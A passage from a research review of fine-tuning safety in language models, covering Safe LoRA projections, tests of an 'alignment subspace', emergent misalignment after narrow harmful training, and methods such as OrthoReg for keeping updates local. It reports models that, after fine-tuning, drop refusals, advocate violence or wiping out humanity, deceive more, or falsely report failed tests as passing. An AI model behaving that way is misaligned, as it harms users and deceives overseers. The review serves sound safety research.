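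Safe LoRA nevertheless worked well in its first tests. Fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on Alpaca raised its non-refusal rate on harmful requests to 86.7%, and Safe LoRA reduced this to 6.7%. After training on 100 openly harmful examples, the model repaired with Safe LoRA had the same non-refusal rate as the original (3.03%) and nearly the same general quality score (6.34 out of 10, compared with 6.31 for the original).

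That close match may be a clue to how the method works. The exact projection onto V's directions is V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ. If V is square and invertible, as the difference between two fully trained square matrices usually is, this product is the identity matrix and leaves the update unchanged. Hsu and colleagues report that the exact version also repaired the model, which suggests that V was not invertible in practice or that rounding errors mattered. By default they use a faster approximation, VVᵀ/‖V‖, where ‖V‖ is V's length. It multiplies the part of the update along each of V's output directions by σ²/‖V‖, where σ is V's singular value for that direction, so it is not a projection. These multipliers add up to ‖V‖. In a matrix with 4,096 output directions and a ‖V‖ of 10, for example, they would average about 0.002, so the approximation would nearly erase most of the update.

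A Safe LoRA-style projection probably does more than shrink the update. Lee and colleagues compared one with shrinking the update by the same amount. The projection did better on ordinary harmful updates, but no better on updates designed to get around such repairs.

Independent tests of Safe LoRA have had mixed results. Vishnubhotla and colleagues fine-tuned four Llama and Qwen models on four tasks and chose the most accurate version from each method. Safe LoRA's version gave fewer harmful answers than ordinary LoRA's in 11 of the 16 combinations and more in the other five. On science questions with Llama-8B, Safe LoRA gave 6.7% harmful answers and was 69.9% accurate, compared with 3.6% and 74.1% for ordinary LoRA. Safe LoRA's least harmful version gave fewer harmful answers than ordinary LoRA's most accurate version in 15 of the 16 combinations, but this comparison favors Safe LoRA because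 only its version was chosen for safety. Some of the harm scores are also unreliable, because models trained to give one-word answers replied incoherently to the safety prompts. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey with its own experiments, also found that Safe LoRA's success depended on the model's architecture.

*CSULoRA* (2026) still uses the idea behind Safe LoRA. It softens the projection but treats the main directions of the same difference as "practical proxies" for the directions relevant to alignment.

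### Testing the alignment subspace

Ponkshe et al. asked whether those main directions are specifically related to safety. They used Llama-3.2 1B, Llama-2 7B, and Qwen-2.5 at 1.5B, 3B and 7B. For each weight matrix, they took the singular value decomposition of the difference between the chat model and the base model, and used the k strongest output directions as the columns of a matrix U. These directions span the candidate safety subspace, and P = UUᵀ projects onto it.

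Ponkshe et al. then fine-tuned the chat model on 20,000 mathematics problems to get a useful update, and separately on 4,000 harmful answers to get a harmful one. An update Δ splits into PΔ, the part inside the subspace, and Δ − PΔ, the part orthogonal to it. The "parallel" scheme adds only PΔ to the chat model, and the "orthogonal" scheme adds only Δ − PΔ. They varied k from 1% to 99% of the available directions.

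One control drew k directions at random from the same decomposition, so it still used the alignment update but not its strongest directions. The other took its directions from a matrix of random numbers.

The first measurement was the energy-kept ratio, ‖PΔ‖²/‖Δ‖², which is the share of the update's squared length that lies inside the subspace. For useful updates, harmful updates and controls, the ratio rose in proportion to k, so a quarter of the directions held about a quarter of the energy. By this measure, a harmful update is no closer to the main alignment directions than a mathematics update is, or than chance would produce. A provider screening customers' updates could not use this ratio to tell the two apart.

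The behavioural results did depend on the directions. The table shows the results when Ponkshe et al. kept only a quarter of the directions. It lists accuracy for the models trained on mathematics, and harmfulness (on a scale from 1 to 5) for the models trained on harmful answers.

| Part of the update applied | Qwen-2.5 1.5B, accuracy | Qwen-2.5 1.5B, harmfulness | Llama-2 7B, accuracy | Llama-2 7B, harmfulness |
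|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (chat model) | 47% | 1.55 | 20% | 1.74 |
| Main alignment directions | 53% | 1.80 | 24% | 2.34 |
| Random alignment directions | 50% | 1.66 | 23% | 1.91 |
| Directions of a random matrix | 50% | 1.65 | 23% | 1.91 |
| All | 61% | 2.09 | 30% | 3.41 |

In Qwen, the main alignment directions produced 43% of the full gain in accuracy and 46% of the full rise in harmfulness. The controls produced about 20% of each. Ponkshe et al. conclude that any update along these directions has a large effect, whether useful or harmful.

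Llama-2 fits that description less well. The main directions produced 36% of the rise in harmfulness and 40% of the gain in accuracy, while the controls produced 10% and 30%. Compared with the controls, then, the main directions seem to have increased harmfulness more than accuracy. This is uncertain, because a gap of one percentage point on a test of 1,319 problems could easily be chance. Either way, the result undermines the reasoning behind Safe LoRA, because confining a harmful update to the main alignment directions made it more harmful than confining it to random ones.

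Next, Ponkshe et al. tried to filter out harm by fine-tuning on a mixture of 80% mathematics and 20% harmful answers, then removing the part of the update inside the subspace. This reduced both usefulness and harmfulness. In Llama-2, the mixture had raised accuracy from 20% to 30% and harmfulness from 1.74 to 3.08. Removing half of the directions lowered accuracy to 25% to 26% and harmfulness to 2.09 to 2.15, whether the directions came from the alignment update or from either control. Harmfulness lost more than two-thirds of its rise and accuracy about half of its gain, so the trade-off is not strictly proportional, although the paper describes it that way. But a random filter had the same effect, so knowing the alignment directions did not help.

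### Which updates resemble each other?

Safety directions might lie outside the main alignment directions, so Ponkshe et al. compared whole updates with each other. For each update, they took enough of the strongest output directions to cover a chosen share of its squared length. They measured the overlap between these sets much as Zhou and colleagues did for input directions, on the same scale from 0 (orthogonal) to 1. When two sets differed in size, they divided by the smaller number of directions.

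Harmful training undoes safety training, so if both acted on a special set of safety directions, the harmful and alignment updates should overlap most. The measure ignores signs, so it doesn't matter that they push in opposite directions. All the pairs overlapped more than chance, but in every layer of every model the most similar pair was the useful and harmful updates, not the harmful and alignment updates.

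A shared starting point may explain that ranking. The useful and harmful fine-tunes both started from the chat model, while the alignment update started from the base model. Ponkshe et al. also made a more specific safety update by training base models only on safe answers. In that comparison, the useful update and the safety update were the closest pair, which a shared starting point can't explain.

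However, that safety training didn't work very well. It lowered Llama-2's harmfulness score only from 4.27 to 3.54, while the official chat model scores 1.74. The update may therefore contain little of what makes a well-trained model refuse harmful requests. Ponkshe et al. got the same outcome when they repeated the weight experiments on a model trained for safety on human preferences, but they did this only for the smallest Llama.

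The overlap measure could also miss separate safety directions, because it compares the directions that make up most of an update's length, and safety could depend on a few that make up very little of it. The experiment is therefore good evidence that safety doesn't dominate these updates, but weaker evidence that no separate safety directions exist.

Ponkshe et al. found similar overlap in the models' activations. The activations for two sets of harmful prompts were not consistently closer to each other than to those for mathematics prompts. Ponkshe et al. accept that a given model's activations often contain a direction that switches refusals on or off, but they object to the stronger claim that safety has its own stable subspace, which survives further training and can be edited without affecting other abilities.

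### Three kinds of safety direction

Wei et al. broke refusals while sparing most general ability, whereas Ponkshe et al. found safety and general learning thoroughly mixed. These findings seem to conflict, but the two papers studied different objects, and neither studied the one the first premise depends on.

A small invented model makes this easier to see. Suppose a model has three weights and refuses a dangerous request whenever the score

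a + 20b + 2c − 6

is above zero. Before safety training, a = 0, b = 0 and c = 3, so the score is 0 and the model complies. Safety training raises a to 1. The score is now 1, and the model refuses.

| Weight | Change during safety training | Fall in the score if we set it to zero | Fall in the score if we lower it by 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| b | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| c | 0 | 6 | 0.2 |

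The alignment update lies entirely along a, which is where Safe LoRA and Ponkshe et al. would look. Removing c does the most damage, and the importance score that Wei and colleagues used would rank it first. But refusals are most sensitive to b. A later update that lowers only b, by 0.1, is exactly orthogonal to the alignment update and leaves c unchanged, yet the refusal score falls to −1 and the model complies. The deletion test would give b a score of zero, because b is already zero.

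To claim that an update is orthogonal to safety, we need to know which weight directions safe outputs are sensitive to, and these are the directions of those outputs' gradients. Springer and colleagues tried to find them with the Fisher matrix, but that matrix depends on the prompts used to compute it and changes as the weights change.

An update orthogonal to all the safety directions would leave refusals intact to first order, even if those directions also mattered for coding. But a coding update would then be likely to use them. The two sides agree on this more than their titles suggest. When Wei and colleagues removed the single most important safety direction from each matrix without first excluding the directions used for ordinary instructions, accuracy fell to 0.38, about what guessing would score. The directions that matter most for refusing also seem to matter for nearly everything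 else, so a provider that blocked updates along them would probably stop customers from teaching the model much.

All of these searches also tested for refusals or for harmful answers to openly dangerous requests, and none looked for directions that affect honesty. To apply the first premise to the software company's coding update, the provider would also need to know which weight changes make the model more likely to report that a failed test passed.

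## Why does narrow harmful training change behaviour everywhere?

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 ordinary coding requests, each answered with code that had an undisclosed security flaw. Afterwards the model sometimes gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. For example, it suggested violence as a way to make quick money and argued for wiping out humanity. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment, meaning broadly harmful behaviour that appears after training on narrow harmful data.

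The model gave misaligned answers in 20% of samples on eight selected questions, but in only 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that Betley and colleagues chose the eight after seeing the results, because those questions showed interesting behaviour. The lower figure is therefore the better estimate of how often the model misbehaves, though most later studies use the eight questions.

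Betley and colleagues also trained a model on the same kind of flawed code, but this time the user asked for it as material for a security course. The broad misalignment largely disappeared. The two models learned to write nearly identical code, so the code alone can't determine how far the change spreads.

Emergent misalignment is the clearest counterexample to the idea that updates are local. The training inputs were all coding requests, but the model's behaviour also changed on questions about money and politics, even though there was no second update that could have interfered. This goes further than the loss of refusals after harmless training, because the model gives harmful answers that nobody requested. If the software company's engineers unknowingly approved enough vulnerable code, the company's dataset would resemble the one Betley and colleagues used. Tests of coding alone could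 then find the flawed code but not the advice about violence.

The effect is far from universal. Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 open models on insecure code and on secure code, with two random seeds each, and compared them on 240 sentence completions. Only two models were significantly worse after training on insecure code than on secure code with both seeds, and each of those models had more than 200 billion weights.

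Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets. They discarded every test item that belonged to the training set's own subject, so their results measure spillover directly. They tested for eight kinds of bad behaviour and calculated each change as

(r′ − r) / (1 − r),

where r and r′ are the rates of that behaviour before and after fine-tuning. A value of 0 means no change and 1 means the worst possible rate. The average ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, with no clear relation to size. Training on good answers to the same prompts had almost no effect, so the cause was the harmful answers and not fine-tuning as such.

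The two studies disagree about size, but they used different data. Schreiber and Goldstein's main result comes from training on insecure code, which seems to cause little misalignment in most open models. Domingues and colleagues asked their insecure-code models the eight original questions and found an average misalignment rate of 0.00, compared with 0.18 after training on incorrect financial advice.

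### The broad change is easier to learn

Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, asked why training on something like bad medical advice doesn't produce a model that gives bad medical advice and otherwise behaves normally. They found that such a model exists. To reach it, they added a penalty for changing the model's answers in other domains:

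total loss = loss on the harmful examples + λ × KL divergence from the original model on other prompts.

This penalty pushes the model towards something close to the out-of-domain condition of weight disentanglement. Ordinary fine-tuning has no such penalty, so its loss is the same whether or not the model's answers change outside the fine-tuning domain. Something else must determine which of the two solutions training finds.

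Soligo and colleagues found that the broad solution was more efficient than the narrow one, fitting the harmful examples better for a weight change of the same size. It was also more stable, because its loss rose less when they perturbed the weights. They also found that the direction that produces broad misalignment had more influence on the model's predictions for pre-training text, as *Follow the Gradient* (2026) notes in its summary of the argument. That would make sense if pre-training had already given the model a general way to represent harmful speakers, but not a way to represent someone who is harmful only about medicine.

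An invented model with two weights shows how efficiency can cause spillover. Let s be a weight that affects every answer and m a weight that affects only medical answers. The model's tendency to give harmful advice is 3s + m on medical questions and 3s on all others. Both weights start at zero, and the training target is a tendency of 3 on medical questions.

| Solution | s | m | Length of the update | Score on medical questions | Score on other questions |
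|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.95 | 3 | 2.7 |
| Training with the penalty | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

Both solutions fit the training data perfectly, but the narrow one needs an update about three times as long. Gradient descent finds the solution with the shorter update because the medical score is three times as sensitive to s as to m, so each step changes s three times as much as m.

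The model also shows why a narrow solution might not last. If training continues without the penalty until the medical score rises from 3 to 4, the score on other questions rises by 0.9. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, describe the penalty as fragile because misalignment spread again in the real models after a little more training without it. A customer who fine-tunes a model that somebody else has narrowed could therefore undo the narrowing.

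### Penalising change on the training data is different

The effect of a KL penalty depends on which prompts it is computed on. Kaczér and colleagues also used one, but computed it on the training examples. This is convenient for a provider, who may not know which other prompts matter, but it penalises learning the task as well as changes elsewhere.

They compared this with adding general, harmless examples to the training data, equal to 5% of its size. They chose examples that misaligned models predict much worse than the original model does, and left out refusals because these made the trained model less coherent. The table gives the share of misaligned answers from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, first on general questions and then on questions from the training domain.

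| Harmful training data | No defence | KL penalty on the training data | Harmless examples mixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 4.0% / 51.6% | 0.4% / 25.7% | 0.3% / 52.8% |
| Legal advice | 25.3% / 22.7% | 2.2% / 8.7% | 0.8% / 21.7% |
| Medical advice | 19.8% / 51.7% | 1.6% / 35.8% | 1.5% / 52.4% |
| Security advice | 26.3% / 16.8% | 2.0% / 6.6% | 1.3% / 18.2% |

The KL penalty removed about nine-tenths of the broad misalignment, but it also removed between 31% and 62% of the narrow behaviour. It could block harmless learning too. In an arithmetic task that swapped the meanings of symbols such as plus and minus, a model fine-tuned without the penalty reached 30% accuracy on the simplest swap, while the penalised model scored zero.

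Mixing in harmless examples removed most of the broad change and left the narrow behaviour almost unchanged. This is good independent evidence that the same weights can hold the narrow behaviour without the broad one. However, each figure comes from a single run, and the general test consists only of the eight familiar questions in three formats, so a model could pass it and still misbehave elsewhere. Domingues and colleagues cite work by Dubiński and others in which some defences only hid the misalignment, which returned when a prompt resembled the training context.

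### A persona that was there before the fine-tune

Soligo and colleagues' explanation depends on the model already having something general that training can strengthen. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Mohammed Nadaf looked for it in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any harmful training. Nadaf ran the same answer through the model twice, once after a system prompt that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one that described the speaker as cautious. Because the answer was identical, the difference in the model's hidden states came from the descriptions of the speaker.

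Nadaf did this for medicine, finance, sports and code, and kept the four strongest directions of difference in each domain. The sets of directions from different domains overlapped by 0.51 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with about 0.0008 expected by chance. Writing-style directions found the same way overlapped even more (0.80), so overlap between domains isn't unique to persona directions. But about 82% of the shared persona subspace lay outside the shared style subspace.

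Nadaf's intervention is stronger evidence. Nadaf fine-tuned the model on harmful data while removing the persona subspace from its hidden states at every step. The rate of broad misalignment was 0.0%, compared with 27.7% without the intervention and 27.5% when Nadaf removed a random subspace of the same dimension. Adding the persona subspace to the model's hidden states without any fine-tuning produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time.

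These directions can produce broad misalignment, and blocking them during training prevents it. But the blocked model also lost the narrow behaviour, with its score for giving the kind of bad answers it had trained on falling from 0.90 to 0.00. Nadaf notes that the link between these two results is partly built into the measurement, because both come from the same ratings of how aligned an answer is. Either way, blocking the directions stopped the harmful training from working, so the experiment doesn't show how to keep the effects of such training local.

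Nadaf next applied the same projection to the gradient of the weights, so that the trained matrices could not change along the persona directions. Broad misalignment was 26.6%, compared with 26.7% without the projection, and the model learned the narrow behaviour nearly as well as before. The two experiments trained different sets of matrices, so results can be reliably compared only within each experiment. The second experiment is still a very direct test of whether orthogonality in the weights protects behaviour, and it showed no protection.

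One plausible reason is that the original matrices can already produce outputs along the persona directions. If an update changes the inputs to one of these matrices, its output along those directions can grow even if its own weights stay the same. An update can therefore be orthogonal to the persona subspace in every matrix and still move the hidden states into that subspace.

### Pushing the model the other way

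Pushing a model away from a misalignment persona direction during training can make it more misaligned afterwards. When Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, did this to Qwen2.5-7B while training it on bad medical advice, broad misalignment rose from 24.2% to 49.7%, averaged over three runs. Pushes of the same size along random directions left the rate between 15.5% and 19.4%. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that the optimiser compensated for the push by strengthening the persona in the weights, so the persona appeared at full strength once the push was removed.

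This doesn't contradict Nadaf's result, because removing a direction from the hidden states makes it unavailable, whereas subtracting a fixed amount leaves it available and creates pressure during training to increase it. But it does mean that even a provider with a correct list of harmful directions could make the model worse by using them in the wrong way.

Drake and Eberstadt also tested whether the fine-tuned model is drifting back towards its state before safety training, as Poppi and Lukas proposed for lost refusals. They fine-tuned the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on secure or insecure code, using either LoRA or full fine-tuning. All four combinations moved the hidden states back towards the base model by about the same amount, with cosines of −0.75 to −0.80 along the direction from the base model to the instruction-tuned model. Only LoRA on insecure code produced noticeable misalignment,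 so this drift isn't enough to cause misalignment by itself, at least in this model. The amount of drift may be unusual, because they trained the models on plain text without the usual chat format.

Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, trace the shared mechanism to particular attention heads, the components that move information between words. They trained three LoRA versions of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, one each on harmful medical, financial and sports advice. When they ranked the heads by their contribution to misalignment, three heads appeared in the top five for all three models. Restoring each model's top five heads to their original output reduced misalignment from 38.9% to 22.9% in the medical model, from 50.7% to 12.5% in the financial model and from 41.7% to 11.1% in the sports model. These heads contribute to the misalignment, but a good part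 of it comes from something else, particularly in the medical model.

### What the angles would have told a tester

For prompts unrelated to the training data, Nadaf also computed the gradient of the model's preference for a misaligned answer over an aligned one. He then measured the cosine between that gradient and the first training step on various datasets.

| First step of training on | Cosine with the misalignment gradient |
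|---|---|
| Insecure code | 0.0192 |
| Harmless chat | 0.0233 |
| Insecure code with prompts and answers mismatched | 0.0316 |
| A random direction | 0.0000029 |

A cosine of 0.0192 corresponds to an angle of about 89 degrees, so the first training step on insecure code looks almost orthogonal to misalignment. But that cosine is more than 6,000 times as large as the cosine for a random direction.

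Comparing the cosine with chance doesn't make it a reliable measure of harm, because harmless chat has a higher cosine than insecure code. The finished updates of three broadly misaligned models had projections on this gradient five to seven times smaller than the first step on insecure code did. A provider who ranked updates this way would have been most suspicious of the harmless data and least suspicious of the misaligned models.

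In a more careful comparison, the first training step on insecure code raised the preference for misaligned answers slightly more than the first step on the same code with an educational request. This was true in 69% of 75 groups of prompts, and the difference was about 7% of the effect the two steps shared. The models' written answers did not show the same pattern. After full training, the insecure-code models gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time and the educational ones 4.5% to 8.0%, the reverse of what Betley and colleagues found in GPT-4o. The best-known control for emergent misalignment therefore failed to replicate in the model on which this whole account is based.

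Subtracting the persona component from a finished update also left the misalignment in place. That component made up only 0.3% of the total weight change. Removing the persona subspace from a trained model's hidden states as it generated answers eliminated only 36% of the misalignment, though the same operation during training had prevented all of it.

### Spreading bad data across domains

Nadaf found that training a model on bad data from four domains together increased misalignment more than training on each domain separately and adding the weight changes. He kept the total fixed at about 230,000 tokens, spread across the four domains, and compared the jointly trained model with a merge of four models, each trained on one domain's share. Joint training raised the log-probability of misaligned answers by 128.2, and the merge raised it by 115.6.

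This is weaker evidence for a special interaction than it first appears. A mixture of harmless data from four domains raised the same log-probability by 115.2, so only about a tenth of the rise was due to the data being harmful. When Nadaf also counted changes in the probability of aligned answers, the comparison with the merge reversed. When the models generated answers, the four-domain model was misaligned 26.9% of the time and the single-domain models 15.4% on average, a difference that could be due to chance. The model trained on the harmless mixture was misaligned 1.0% of the time. The experiment doesn't support the idea that dilution protects a model, but it doesn't firmly establish that spreading the data across domains increases misalignment.

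### The spread has a pattern

Narrow harmful training does not change behaviour everywhere. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that one can predict from the original model how misalignment will spread. They fine-tuned six models on four harmful datasets, in 12 combinations, and tested them on 822 real user prompts that leave room for a harmful answer. For each prompt, they measured its distance from the average training prompt in the original model's hidden states.

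The closer a prompt was to the training data, the more harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73, compared with −0.07 before fine-tuning. The −0.73 figure overstates how well closeness predicts a single answer, because the researchers averaged the scores within groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the best layer for each model. It is still useful evidence, and it fits the invented two-weight model, where the answer to a prompt gets worse to the extent that the prompt shares features with the training data.

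The format of the training data affected how much misalignment it produced. Li and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice as a coding exercise in which the model completes a function that returns the advice. They did the same with a dataset of unpopular aesthetic preferences, and rewrote insecure code as answers to someone asking for help. The code versions produced 52.5% less misalignment on average than the advice versions, although the content was the same. Most test questions look like requests for advice, which may be why training on bad advice appears to cause so much misalignment.

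They also dispute that there is a single misalignment direction. In Olmo-3.1-32B, the directions from models trained on medical and financial advice had a cosine of 0.77, but the directions for medical advice and insecure code had a cosine of −0.04. Removing the medical model's own direction cut its misalignment from 4.5% to 1.3%, while removing the insecure-code model's direction raised it to 15.3%. This limits what we can conclude from the shared heads that Haseeb and Tahir found, because all three of their datasets consist of advice. Nadaf's comparison of finished models has the same limitation.

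Li and colleagues conclude that emergent misalignment is not a switch to an evil persona. Their evidence is that when a system prompt tells a model to be evil, the harm it produces has no consistent relation to a prompt's distance from the training data. But the instruction to be evil is present in every conversation, so there is no reason for its effect to fade with distance. The result seems to rule out a persona that is equally active on every prompt, but not one that becomes more active as a prompt gets closer to the training data. The persona account and the distance account may well describe different parts of the same process.

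*Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment Through the Lens of Data-Mediated Transfer* likewise argues that harmful examples "do not induce uniform behavioral spillover". Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) provide the clearest test of what the spread depends on in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*. They combined three topics (medicine, finance and sports) with four tasks (giving advice, tutoring, criticising and summarising), trained a separate model on harmful answers from each of the 12 combinations, and tested every model on all 12.

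Misalignment spread easily between topics but less easily between tasks. A model that learned to tutor badly in medicine also tutored badly in finance, but was less affected when it had to criticise or summarise. After training a medical tutor, a provider would probably treat medicine as the update's "own domain" and re-test medical questions, though the larger risk might be in tutoring every other subject.

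### What makes spillover more or less likely

The training method matters, but not in the direction you would expect from the size of the update. Drake and Eberstadt trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on insecure code using LoRA at different ranks and full fine-tuning.

| Method | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 1 | 10.4% |
| LoRA, rank 8 | 7.4% |
| LoRA, rank 32 | 5.1% |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 1.3% |
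| All weights | 0.3% |

The most restricted update had the broadest effects. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that a low-rank update has too little capacity to build a separate mechanism for insecure code, so it strengthens the existing persona instead. In Wang and colleagues' experiments on CLIP, by contrast, LoRA did more damage to other tasks at higher ranks. Changing the rank can therefore reduce one kind of spillover while increasing another.

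Full fine-tuning doesn't always keep updates local. Fully fine-tuning the same model on bad medical advice produced a misalignment rate of about 22%. The pattern with rank did not appear in the 7B and 14B versions, where insecure code caused little misalignment at any rank. When Drake and Eberstadt penalised the length of the full update, the model gradually stopped writing insecure code, but the misalignment rate stayed at about 1% or below. Shortening the update did not make its effects broad, so length alone doesn't explain the difference between the methods.

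How openly harmful the training data looks is a poor predictor of how much misalignment it causes. In independent ratings of four datasets, extreme-sports advice was the most openly harmful and insecure code the least. After full fine-tuning, the misalignment rates were 21.7% for medical advice, 13.9% for financial advice, 6.4% for sports and 0.1% for code. Misalignment can also rise when the data contains nothing harmful. Askin and colleagues trained a copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics answers written by a misaligned version of the same model. On questions about medicine and sports, the copy gave misaligned answers 25.6% of the time, compared with 6.7% for the original. A filter for harmful content would find nothing to remove from this training data, though some of the rise may be an ordinary effect of training on mathematics.

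In their experiments, prompts that leave more room for a coherent harmful answer, such as an open question about a risky investment, also produced more misalignment than requests to summarise a passage. In small models trained on artificial data, misalignment spread further on tasks that the model had already learned well. They suggest this is because a well-learned task uses the same computation in every domain, so changing it in one domain changes it in all of them. If that holds for real language models, the shared computation that makes a model good at general tasks would also make its updates less local, but the result comes from only six artificial tasks.

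Longer training makes spillover more likely. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of their models during training and looked for the last one with no significant misalignment. On average, these copies had already learned 93% of the insecure-code task. For DeepSeek-V3.1, the last such copy came after only 8 of 40 steps. Finding no significant misalignment does not prove that a model is safe, and they could choose the stopping point only by testing for misalignment outside the task.

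*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) is less encouraging about early stopping. In most cases, misalignment rose steadily as the training loss fell. Across 29 learning-rate schedules for one model and dataset, the paper reports no case where a model reached a similar or lower loss with better broad alignment. The two results may be compatible, because the training loss can keep falling long after a model has learned to produce insecure code reliably. Stopping early would then mean a somewhat worse fit to the training examples but little loss of the skill.

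None of these factors predicts behaviour precisely enough to replace testing. Distance from the training data could help a provider decide which prompts to test first, since measuring it requires only the original model. But when Li and colleagues added a few random tokens to the end of the eight standard questions, harmfulness scores varied by 50 to 75 points out of 100 across versions of the same question, and distance did not predict the changes.

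The choice of behaviours to test matters as much as the choice of prompts. Domingues and colleagues compared pairs of fine-tuned models with identical misalignment rates on the eight questions. In 68% of the pairs, at least one of their eight behaviours differed by more than 0.20, and the largest gap was usually in deception. Gemma-4-31B looked fairly resistant, with an average change of 0.079 across all behaviours, but its change in deception was 0.425. If a model deceived in half of the test cases before fine-tuning, a change of that size would raise that to about 71%.

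## Can training keep an update's effects local?

Training can influence how far an update's effects spread. Soligo and colleagues made a harmful update narrow by penalising changes to the model's answers in other domains. Other researchers have built similar aims into ordinary fine-tuning, and their methods often reduce interference between merged tasks or preserve refusals that ordinary fine-tuning would have weakened. But each method protects something its designers chose in advance, and where they also measured other behaviour, that behaviour often changed.

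### Separate features for separate tasks

Liu and colleagues attribute weight disentanglement to what they call task-feature specialisation. They treat each column of a weight matrix as detecting one feature of the input. A feature belongs to a task if it affects the model's output on that task's inputs, and a model is specialised if no feature belongs to more than one task.

They prove that specialisation is enough for the in-domain clause, provided the model's outputs change linearly with its weights. Under that assumption, the effect of task 2's vector on an input x from task 1 is a sum with one term per feature:

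τ₂·J(x) = (change to feature 1's weights)·(gradient for those weights) + (the same for feature 2) + …

If a feature belongs to task 2, the output on x doesn't depend on it, so the gradient is zero. If it doesn't belong to task 2, training on task 2 never changes its weights, so the change is zero. Every term is therefore zero. The argument is valid, but its assumptions contain most of the conclusion, and ordinary fine-tuning of CLIP is not linear.

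Liu and colleagues also derive that the columns for different tasks' features should be orthogonal in a specialised model's weight matrices. The angles between columns in CLIP ViT-B/16 cluster around 90 degrees. Angles between random columns with several hundred entries would too, so this is little evidence of specialisation.

### OrthoReg

Real tasks share features, so Liu and colleagues propose a training penalty called OrthoReg. It adds to the task's loss

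λ × ‖ΔWᵀΔW − I‖²,

summed over the weight matrices, where ΔW is the change to a matrix and I is the identity. The penalty is zero when the columns of ΔW are at right angles to each other and each has length 1.

The penalty conveniently needs no data from other tasks, but it therefore contains no information about the behaviour we want to preserve. For a matrix with 768 columns, the penalty is 768 when the update is zero, even though such an update is perfectly local. It falls to zero if the update's columns are orthogonal and each have length 1, although the update's total length in that matrix is then about 28.

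Liu and colleagues also offer a proof that OrthoReg promotes disentanglement even when tasks share features. The proof, in their supplement, assumes that the gradients on task 1's inputs all point in nearly the same direction as τ₁. This lets them use the angle between τ₂ and τ₁ in place of the angle that matters, which is between τ₂ and a gradient. Small errors in this substitution matter, because an update exactly orthogonal to τ₁ can still have a cosine of 0.17 with a gradient that is 10 degrees away from τ₁.

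The proof then treats the two updates as independent random matrices with orthogonal columns, which are very likely to be nearly orthogonal to each other. Liu and colleagues argue that the orthogonal columns make this more likely, but the average squared cosine between two random matrices with n entries is 1/n with or without them. The penalty did make task vectors more orthogonal in their experiments, but the proof doesn't explain why.

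Both theorems concern interference between tasks. For inputs that belong to no task, the supplement relies on the analogy mentioned earlier. That analogy does not hold for the OrthoReg theorem, because the proof compares each input's gradient with the vector for that input's own task. A question about a medicine's dose has no such vector when the company trains only on code. The out-of-domain clause, the one the software company needs, therefore remains unproved.

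### Better merges, weaker specialists

OrthoReg improved merges of the eight usual CLIP tasks. The last column below is a rough estimate of the separate specialists' accuracy, calculated by dividing the merged accuracy by the share kept.

| Model and training | Merged accuracy | Share of single-task accuracy kept | Implied single-task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32, ordinary | 70.3% | 77.6% | 91% |
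| ViT-B/32, OrthoReg | 73.4% | 93.9% | 78% |
| ViT-L/14, ordinary | 84.1% | 89.2% | 94% |
| ViT-L/14, OrthoReg | 88.2% | 100.1% | 88% |

The merged models gained three or four points, but the share kept rose largely because the specialists got worse. Liu and colleagues nevertheless interpret the 100.1% as a near-total absence of interference. A company that deploys one update without merging would lose some skill and get none of the benefit to merging. OrthoReg adds relatively little training time. Liu and colleagues report that training ViT-L/14 on car models took 177 minutes with OrthoReg, 158 without it, and 281 with linearised fine-tuning.

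Fine-tuning only a model's attention modules, an older and simpler method, does at least as well in the smaller model, ViT-B/32. Jin and colleagues proposed it in 2024, and it leaves about 70% of the weights in ViT-L/14 unchanged. For ViT-B/32, Liu and colleagues measured a merged accuracy of 78.1% with this method and 80.9% when they combined it with OrthoReg.

### Penalising the effect itself

Yoshida, Naraki and colleagues (2025), in *Mastering Task Arithmetic*, penalise the first-order effect of an update on other tasks. For tasks A and B, they define

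τJp = ½(‖τ_A·J(x_B)‖² + ‖τ_B·J(x_A)‖²),

averaged over inputs x_A and x_B from the two tasks. The name stands for "τ-Jacobian product". Each product is the first-order effect of one task's vector on the other task's input, so τJp measures interference more directly than a cosine does. Squaring stops effects of opposite sign from cancelling.

If τJp is zero in a linearised model, the disentanglement error is also zero, so Yoshida and colleagues train linearised models. During fine-tuning, they add a penalty on how much the update changes the model's outputs on inputs from the other tasks. The penalty doesn't require labels for these inputs, and they use only one other task at each step to save computation.

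Yoshida and colleagues found that, across the 28 pairs of CLIP tasks, pairs with a lower τJp tended to merge better, with correlations of −0.61 to −0.84 depending on model size. Zhou and colleagues found almost no correlation between the cosine and merge quality. The comparison isn't quite fair, because Zhou and colleagues used ordinary fine-tuning, while Yoshida and colleagues combined models trained with the penalty and models trained without it in the same plot. Part of the correlation Yoshida and colleagues found may reflect the difference between the two training methods.

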